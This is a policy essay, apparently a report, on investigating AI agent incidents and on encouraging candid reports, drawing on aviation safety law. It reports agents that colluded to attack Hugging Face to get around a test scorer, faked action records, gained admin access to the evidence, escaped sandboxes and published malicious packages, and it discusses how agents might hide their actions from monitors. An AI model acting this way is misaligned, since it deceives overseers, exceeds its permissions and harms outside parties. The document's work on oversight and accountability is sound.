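Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the intended method, which the test's designers estimate was true of roughly 30–40% of the targets. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents could produce the secret flags that the test required, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked another company partly to get around the check they expected, which OpenAI had not implemented.

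This matters for prevention. Guarding the answers better would not have removed the motive, whereas removing impossible tasks might have.

One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Others took on work from it and delegated parts to further agents. The agents developed rules for putting actions on hold or vetoing them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers".

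At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of actions. The examples found came from small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

### What they could not establish

The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They also can't rule out that agents altered the evidence, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the computers storing it.

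The larger gaps come from the agreed scope. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators could not pursue this, and they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

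An investigation under aviation's rules would have covered all of that, and why OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm so late. Only OpenAI has investigated the failure of its safeguards in detail, though its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and said, but weak evidence about why OpenAI let it happen.

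### Anthropic's review and Europe's demands

Anthropic investigated its own cases first. A company can do this quickly and with complete access, but Anthropic also chose the search terms and interpreted the results. It deserves credit for later correcting both its count and its view of the causes, but outsiders had no way to check its original findings.

METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, separately from its other work on the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That other work shows how much access depends on the developer's consent. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, and they had access only to the company's internal risk report. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the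 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact the review, but METR could disclose whether it had. Anthropic improved these terms voluntarily and could worsen them again.

The EU's AI Office, which found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient, does not need a developer's consent to investigate. Since August 2026, a developer has faced a fine if it gives incomplete or misleading answers to the Office's information requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received information requests by 26 August. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff, according to Fortune (2026).

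These powers would have closed several gaps in the Hugging Face investigation. For example, the AI Office could have asked about events after 13 July whether or not OpenAI wanted to discuss them. But the office's purpose is to check compliance, so an honest answer may lead to a fine, and a company's lawyers will write its replies with that in mind. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office also says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Its staff is small for the task. Agence Europe reported before the new powers began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the Commission has since announced 38 additional posts.

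### The evidence to keep

AI operators need to record evidence during every run in which an agent could reach outside systems, just as an airliner's recorders start before anyone knows there will be an accident. At NIST's May workshop, a speaker from the security company Zenity warned that investigations "collapse" if nobody has captured the conditions of a run beforehand, according to an abstract published by NIST (2026).

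The federal guidance of October 2026 covers most of the necessary items. National Law Review lists model weights, intermediate checkpoints (saved versions from training), test environments, network logs, reasoning traces and rejected tool calls, along with tamper-resistant logs that show the time of each step. A statute would also have to set fixed periods, for which the following are reasonable minimums.

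| Record | What it can establish | Who holds it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and tool calls, each with its time | The sequence of events | Operator | 12 months |
| Refused and blocked actions | What the agent tried, and which safeguard worked | Operator | 12 months |
| Reasoning traces | Possible motives | Operator, or developer if only it can see them | 12 months |
| Exact model version, weights and settings | Whether the behaviour recurs | Developer | 12 months after last use |
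| Copy of the test environment and its instructions | What the agent could reach and what it was told | Operator or evaluator | 12 months |
| Outgoing network addresses, matched to runs | Whose agent it was | Operator and cloud host | 12 months |
| Monitoring alerts and staff decisions | What people knew, and when | Operator | 12 months |

Keeping transcripts for twelve months would have covered the slowest detection among the 2026 cases. Anthropic reported its January incident in September, about eight months later. A company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would have had none left from the incident by then.

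After an incident, the operator should keep everything related to it until the investigator releases it. US aviation law already requires aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes custody of them or gives permission (49 CFR 830.10). The duty has to start immediately. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the voice recorder, which kept only two hours of audio, overwrote the relevant recording before anybody saved it.

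The transcripts in the Hugging Face records gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Resets of the agents' computing environments also erased parts of many transcripts. Operators should therefore write logs immediately to storage that agents can't reach. They can also calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and deposit the hashes with an outsider every day. Anyone could then detect later changes to a file, but not changes an agent made before the operator calculated the hash.

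Operators should keep the original logs and give the investigator a sealed copy. The investigator should run and supervise its tests of the model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy of the weights, because a thief who stole the copy could run the model. METR, which holds confidential information from several developers, has been a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, without serious consequences.

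Keeping records for a long time conflicts with privacy, especially when they contain customers' conversations. The periods above should apply in full to training, testing and internal use. For public use, operators could keep tool calls and network records for 12 months and delete the text of conversations sooner, unless an incident has occurred.

Legal privilege can also conflict with the investigator's need for evidence. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. A statute should keep legal advice confidential but require companies to give the investigator all logs, transcripts and test results.

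### Runs that cannot be repeated exactly

Accident investigators can retest a broken part, but an AI agent given the same task twice may act differently because its model's output is partly random and the outside systems it uses can change. In the Hugging Face case, each agent's behaviour also depended on hundreds of other agents.

An investigator can still repeat a run many times and measure how often the conduct recurs. If it occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* repeats is:

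1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of reproducing behaviour that occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, an investigator needs about 3 ÷ *p* repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in one of 35 runs in AISI's tests, which would require about 105 repeats. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, 6 in 141,006, the number is about 70,000. A dozen repeats would probably not reproduce the behaviour at either rate, so an operator that sees nothing in that many has shown very little. These figures assume that the runs are independent and the conditions unchanged.

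Repeats are most useful for comparing conditions. An investigator could test a possible cause directly by giving one group of agents impossible tasks and another group solvable ones, then checking whether only the first group looks for ways to cheat. Such tests require the original model, so an operator that deactivates a model after an incident should preserve it in a form that an investigator can run safely.

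### Models' accounts of their own reasons

When a model explains its conduct afterwards, it generates new text without a reliable memory to draw on. Reasoning written during the run is better evidence because it came before the action. At Hugging Face, that reasoning explained conduct that looked pointless from outside, such as continuing to attack after obtaining the flags. But a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its choice, and an agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may write it with that reader in mind.

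Investigators should treat reasoning traces like witness statements and check them against the logs. For example, if an agent wrote that it believed a target was fictional, investigators can check whether it took precautions that would only make sense if the target were real.

The same caution applies to AI systems that help with the investigation. METR and Redwood had to leave much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because most transcripts were too long for people to read. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no proof that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

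Following the federal advice to include a model from another family might have meant giving OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. An investigator could avoid that by running an openly available model on its own secure computers, though that model might be less capable.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

An incident is hard to attribute unless an operator recognises the activity as its own. The evidence linking DseWiki's agents to OpenAI is partly circumstantial. According to the Russian-language outlet The Insider, the research laboratory Transluce tentatively linked OpenAI to other agents that tried a crude attack on the US Department of Education's website. Neither link is strong enough to support a penalty.

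The name an agent gives is weak evidence of which agent acted. On the Hugging Face message board, any agent could post under any name. One apologised for accidentally impersonating another and triggering an action, and at least 19 agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Operators could use the same technique more reliably by signing an agent's outgoing traffic at a point the agent does not control.

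The operator's network records are the best evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. An operator that records which run used which address, and when, can answer a victim's question within minutes.

A gateway does not help if the agent finds another route out. A victim of the Hugging Face agents could have traced them to the Modal customer whose container they had taken over, and looked no further. An investigator needs the power to question each host in turn until it reaches the operator. Its report should also state whether the attribution is possible, probable or confirmed by the operator's records.

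There are no common standards for investigating these incidents yet. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop discussed better identity controls for AI agents and ways to trace agents' work across several systems. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to work on tracing AI behaviour and may update its logging guidance to cover forensic evidence and the origin of data.

### A small pool of experts

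METR is involved in the outside investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it relies on developers for access and free computing. Few other organisations could do the work, so a rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might leave no qualified investigators.

An investigator can reduce conflicts of interest by paying its experts from public funds or an industry levy, publishing their interests and keeping them off cases that involve a recent employer. It can also hire from related fields, because reconstructing an intrusion or interviewing engineers about a bad decision does not require experience of training models.

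### Where to put the investigator

| Home | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new board | It can examine the regulator and government testers as well as developers | It needs a statute and may have few cases in some years |
| A unit in an AI institute | It already has engineers and secure computers | The institute may be involved, or may depend on developers' goodwill |
| Accredited private investigators | They can start quickly and add staff when needed | They may go easy on companies that could hire them again |

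Two of these weaknesses have already appeared. In case 3, an investigation unit inside AISI would have had to judge its own colleagues. CrowdStrike's work was useful to OpenAI, but a company that the operator brings in is not an independent investigator.

A new board can fail too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 after an executive order, had no power to compel evidence, and several of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

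The best choice is a small board created by statute, with its own power to compel evidence and a few permanent investigators. It could borrow engineers from an AI institute, unless the institute was involved, and appoint accredited private investigators for large cases. The board should choose and pay them, so that the company under investigation is never their client. A small country could instead add an AI unit to its existing accident investigator and share administrative staff and legal expertise. Until a board exists, a regulator could appoint outside investigators case by case, though they would find it harder to criticise the regulator.

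### When an investigation must open

A fixed rule protects the investigator from pressure to overlook an embarrassing incident. The following draft uses the severity grades set out above.

> The board must open an investigation within seven days of a first notice if (a) the provisional grade is 3 or 4; (b) an AI agent falsified or destroyed records, and the operator cannot establish from other records what it did; (c) the operator and an affected party disagree about a fact that could change the grade; or (d) the incident is at least the third within 90 days that appears to share a cause. For any other grade 2 incident, the regulator's senior reviewer decides within 30 days whether to refer it to the board, and records the reasons. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further incidents. The board may compel records, interviews and supervised access to the model. It publishes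 its initial findings within 30 days of opening the investigation and a final report within 12 months. It may close a case early if the grade falls, but must publish its reasons. The operator must preserve evidence from the time it discovers the incident, whatever the board decides.

The Hugging Face incident would qualify under 1(a). The malicious package from Anthropic's tests would also qualify, because it reached fifteen outside systems. The attempt to insert malicious code in AISI's test would go to the senior reviewer as a grade 2 incident. The reviewer would have a good reason to refer it, since otherwise AISI, a government body, would be the only investigator of its own test.

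The false police tip would not qualify alone. If it turned out to have the same cause as Anthropic's visa applications and another of the company's October disclosures, the board would investigate them together under 1(d). An operator could try to avoid this by describing each cause differently, so the regulator should decide whether the incidents appear to be related.

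## Encouraging candid reports: confidentiality, immunity and penalties

The most useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that the same report could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. Developers have reason to worry about this because California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own admission of how often it lost control of its agents. Lawyers who read the complaint will probably advise other developers to put less in writing.

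A regulator can protect people who report incidents, punish those who fail to report them, or do both. Civil aviation has done both for half a century.

### The crash that led to protected reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

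The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report.
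2. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keep no record of the name.
3. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database, and alerts the FAA and others if it reveals a hazard.
4. If the FAA later pursues the reporter over the same event, the reporter produces the stamped slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension.

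The waiver covers only inadvertent violations that do not raise doubts about the reporter's competence. The reporter must file within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, and must have no other violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with names included. A separate rule bars the FAA from using any other report as evidence in an enforcement case.

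In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after he mistakenly flew into controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he believed he had permission to enter. The mistake had no consequences. Without the waiver, he would have had good reason to keep quiet, and nobody would have learned how easily the phrases for granting and refusing entry could be confused.

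### Evidence that protection works

Aviation workers clearly use ASRS, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. A rise in voluntary reports can reflect more mistakes or more candour. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but many other things changed in that time. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

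Denmark offers better evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports. After a 2001 law promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Part of the increase came from minor events that had previously gone unreported, and the figures measure willingness to report rather than safety. Still, a sixtyfold rise is hard to explain without the change in the law.

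Reporting can also be nearly complete where nobody expects blame, as when an aircraft hits a bird. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

### Just culture in European law

EU Regulation 376/2014 protects people who make mandatory or voluntary reports. It defines a just culture as one that does not punish staff for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. National authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent infringement they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies.

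The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required. For example, an engineer might misunderstand a partner's network settings and run a test on machines that are still online, much as happened in Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests. A just-culture rule would protect that engineer, but not a manager who knew the machines were online and ran the test anyway.

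### What AI law protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The ban on retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company is breaking the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw an agent invent identities to deceive a software maintainer could not be sure of meeting that test, though California's general whistleblower law might protect them.

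Developers get confidentiality but no immunity. The reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain them. The exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its copy. Cal OES may also pass a report to "appropriate state agencies", provided that it strongly considers the risks to trade secrets and security.

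In the EU, the AI Office runs an anonymous channel for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. They can report through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing their identity, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Article 87 of the AI Act also applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. Outsiders have fewer options, because the public complaints tool does not cover obligations for general-purpose models, and the separate channel for those obligations is open only to companies that build products on such a model. An affected party like DseWiki would have to write to the AI Office without a dedicated form.

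Several organisations have proposed a safe harbour, which protects those who meet set conditions from penalties or liability. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, published in 2024, proposed protecting developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting framework. It also suggested a kind of bond, which developers would pay on joining and get back gradually as long as they participated in good faith. GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible because a promise of protection would be hard to withdraw later.

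LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a milder European version, in which the AI Office could announce that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will concentrate on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions. This needs no new legislation, but a company's lawyers will give it limited weight because the office could change its mind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different safe harbour, for outside evaluators, who could otherwise face legal threats for testing a company's model.

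### What AI law punishes

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, making certain false statements and breaking the company's own published safety framework. Losing control of an agent is not a violation in itself. A waiver limited to SB 53's penalties would therefore remove little of a developer's legal risk. It would not have affected California's suit against OpenAI, which rests on other laws.

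The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. An executive at the software company Veeam told the outlet that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

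At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. He said that developers that fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable" (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding that the company broke any rule. It also reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and requests for information from a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states.

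A developer that considers a voluntary report has to assume that any of these investigators might eventually read it.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the agents' conduct would probably have fallen under the Act if a human had done the same. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the company learned of it only afterwards. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the Act at all for an autonomous agent's actions.

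Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. On balance, the comparison helps OpenAI, because prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone there intended the unauthorized access. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had intended such access, even though he had not meant to damage the computers.

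LawAI's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* finds a plausible argument for applying the Act anyway, and urges prosecutors to test it. It also asks Congress to extend the Act to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through their AI agents. That would close a gap, and Mishcon de Reya identifies a similar one in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and a company's earlier near-miss reports would be the best proof that it knew of the risk. If Congress makes recklessness a crime without protecting such reports, it will discourage developers from writing them.

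### Where the aviation analogy fails

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) relies on many thousands of individuals, such as pilots, who can each file a report alone. Frontier AI reports come from a handful of companies with large legal departments. Their lawyers review each report and must also consider lawsuits, investors and publicity, which a regulator's waiver of penalties doesn't cover.

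Removing names also works less well in AI than in aviation. A report about an unreleased model that recruited hundreds of other agents would immediately identify its developer, whereas a report about a pilot who misheard a controller could be about any of several hundred thousand pilots.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, argues that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft without anyone's report, while the public learned of the 2026 AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. This is overstated, since Hugging Face and AISI made their own disclosures. But pilots file reports partly because the FAA may already know what they did, and the waiver is worth much less to someone who expects never to be caught.

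The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer precedent because it applies to companies. An airline avoids a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting correction that the FAA accepts. An AI regulator could set the same conditions for developers.

The ASRS model suits people who work for AI developers and evaluators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation employees, and AI could have one for researchers, contractors and test engineers. They hold no licence that a regulator could suspend and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, so they need protection from their employer more than from the state.

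### One near miss, with and without a waiver

Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and the developer's filter stops it. Nobody outside the company knows. The logs show that staff had ignored two earlier warnings about the same weakness. The law does not require a report, because serious harm was not highly probable. The company estimates its costs as follows, using invented figures:

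- Writing the report and answering questions would cost $0.2 million.
- The regulator could impose a $10 million penalty for ignoring the warnings. It would do so in 30% of cases after a voluntary report, and always if the facts came out some other way.
- The chance that the facts come out without a report is 5%.
- In a later lawsuit over a different incident, the facts would cost the company $20 million. If litigants could obtain the report, the chance of this would rise from 5% to 10%.

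Staying silent has an expected cost of 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver, and litigants can use the report | 0.2 + 3.0 + 2.0 = $5.2 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Waiver, but litigants can use the report | 0.2 + 2.0 = $2.2 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Waiver, and litigants cannot use the report | 0.2 + 1.0 = $1.2 million | $1.5 million | Report |

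In this example the waiver changes the company's decision only if the law also keeps the report out of lawsuits. Even then the saving is small, because it depends on the chance of discovery. If *q* is that chance, the company gains by reporting when

q × $10 million > $0.2 million

which means whenever *q* is above 2%. Without the waiver, *q* would have to exceed 32%. A company that is confident nobody will find out still has no financial reason to report. Audits, protected whistleblowers and compulsory log screening all raise *q*, so a regulator that offers a waiver needs them as well. If they raised *q* to 20%, reporting would save the company $1.8 million instead of $0.3 million.

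Real companies weigh other things besides such calculations. Some will report because their staff insist on it or because they want regulators to trust them.

### The case that immunity shields negligence

The aviation scheme for companies has been abused. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under the scheme that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on dozens of aircraft. An FAA supervisor with close ties to the airline accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the aircraft for days before inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million to settle the case. The scheme already required the airline to stop the violation at once, but the official responsible did not enforce this requirement.

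AI developers could exploit a waiver in a similar way. A company might report every escape promptly and promise a correction, then carry on with the same tests, relying on its reports to avoid penalties for carelessness. Flores doubts that legislators or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the disclosures of 2026. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs a South African technology research firm, told ITWeb that the only workable guardrails carry serious consequences "like jail time".

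Immunity may also be unnecessary, though the evidence for this is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their worst incidents in 2026 without any promise of protection, but each came forward only after another company's disclosure. Their openness about incidents that outsiders had already noticed is little evidence that developers would report near misses only they can see. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

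The case against immunity is decisive for incidents that affect outsiders. The victims did not agree to the test, and they often have other evidence that something happened, so the public would lose accountability and gain little information. Immunity is easier to justify for near misses, because without the report the authorities would usually have nothing to punish.

### Separate channels for mandatory and voluntary reports

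*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite design choices. It suggests using several systems, each with one goal. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining mandatory and voluntary reports. The following draft combines both kinds of report for AI.

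> 1. Mandatory reports go to the regulator and do not exempt the reporter from penalties. A developer or evaluator that knowingly fails to report, or reports falsely, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The regulator must reduce any other penalty for an operator that reports promptly and completely.
> 2. Any person or company may voluntarily report a near miss or incident that does not require a mandatory report. Voluntary reports go to a receiving body that cannot impose penalties. This body may not reveal the reporter's identity to the regulator, except to prevent imminent serious harm.
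> 3. If a voluntary report arrives within ten days of discovery, the regulator may not penalise the reporter for the conduct it describes. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate or reckless conduct, harm to an outside party, or a failure that the reporter had already disclosed but not corrected.
> 4. Nobody may use either kind of report as evidence against the person or company that made it, except to prove that the report was false, late or incomplete. Logs, transcripts and witnesses remain available to courts and regulators.
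> 5. Employees, contractors and evaluators may use both channels without permission. A confidentiality agreement that forbids this is void, and nobody may retaliate against them for reporting in good faith.

Paragraph 4 protects the company's written explanation but not the underlying facts. California could still have obtained OpenAI's logs by subpoena and counted the losses of control itself, but it could not have quoted a safety report as an admission. This protection makes litigation slower and more expensive for victims, but it encourages an honest account of what staff knew. Without it, lawyers often remove the detail from reports.

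The exception for uncorrected failures is aimed at companies that repeatedly report the same escape without fixing the cause. To apply it, the receiving body must keep a sealed record of who reported what, which NASA does not do. If the regulator later opens a case and the company claims the waiver, the receiving body can confirm whether the company had made a similar report before.

The receiving body also needs to be independent of the companies. Accascina discusses a proposal for an exchange of AI security findings, drafted by a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance and published by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers", and he objects that no public institution would fill NASA's role. In the United States, NIST would be a reasonable candidate,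 because it cannot fine anyone and already receives voluntary reports under the federal guidance. But that guidance could not bind the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general to a waiver, so Congress and the states would have to legislate.

### Confidential reports and public lessons

Confidentiality should limit what everyone else may learn, but it should never delay a warning to an affected party. Accascina's rule is to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved may correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe, because it could easily treat embarrassment as a security risk.

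California's law is more restrictive, since the public and other developers will get only the annual anonymised summary. LawAI recommends letting Cal OES confidentially alert developers that have the same weakness and publish urgent anonymised findings during the year.

There are so few developers that readers will often be able to identify the company behind an anonymised finding. The receiving body can make this harder by grouping similar near misses from several developers before publishing what they have in common. When a warning is urgent, it can describe only the failed safeguard. If an incident affected outsiders, the regulator should name the operator once it has confirmed the basic facts. The affected parties will usually know the name by then, and they should be free to publish it.

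## Restarting, correcting and sharing lessons

An operator that has stopped its agents will often want to restart them before anyone has finished investigating. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for only 11 days. A regulator therefore has to decide early what an operator must prove before a restart. It also needs a way to make corrections binding and to share the lessons with other developers and countries.

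### The federal practice on restarting

Recovery is the seventh of the ten federal practices. According to National Law Review, the agencies ask an operator to do the following before its agents resume:

1. Rebuild the affected systems from verified copies of the model, its software and its tool settings.
2. Patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
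4. Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepare an after-action report.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which should avoid reinforcing the misconduct or teaching the model to hide it. Either could happen if the developer simply trains the model on its own misconduct.

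The fourth step is the most useful and the easiest to do badly. The arithmetic is the same as for reproducing an incident. Thirty clean replays are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean replays. A replay also tests only the route the agent took last time. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, adds that revised controls should survive a comparable new challenge.

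The practice leaves the decision to restart with the operator's own leaders.

### What the laboratories did

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused again.

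Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites the company's account that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

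These results are credible because they are unflattering. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't exclude a difficult route. The test was also risky, because some of OpenAI's test agents reached the live internet. NIST, NSA and CISA have since advised operators to use AI systems for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

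The company decided when to pause, what to test and whether the results were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after restarting, so no outsider could have objected in time.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. OpenAI's statement also leaves open whether it fixed weaknesses that affect only research systems, where the July and September incidents began. An outside team could settle both points by trying the old exploits and some new ones.

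### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying and relied on a correction that had not been properly tested. On 29 October a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for pilots to the flight manual, but the order did not mention MCAS by name.

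In December the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The estimate assumed that 99 in 100 crews would react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, because it expected the pilots' procedure to control the risk until then.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew carried out part of the procedure but could not regain control, and all 157 people on board died. China suspended 737 MAX flights on 11 March, the EU did so on 12 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

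The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's conditions for return covered much more than the faulty software:

- Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly.
- Airlines installed the software, rerouted some wiring, tested the sensors and flew each aircraft without passengers first.
- Pilots completed new training, including time in a simulator.
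- The FAA inspected each newly built aircraft itself instead of leaving this to Boeing.

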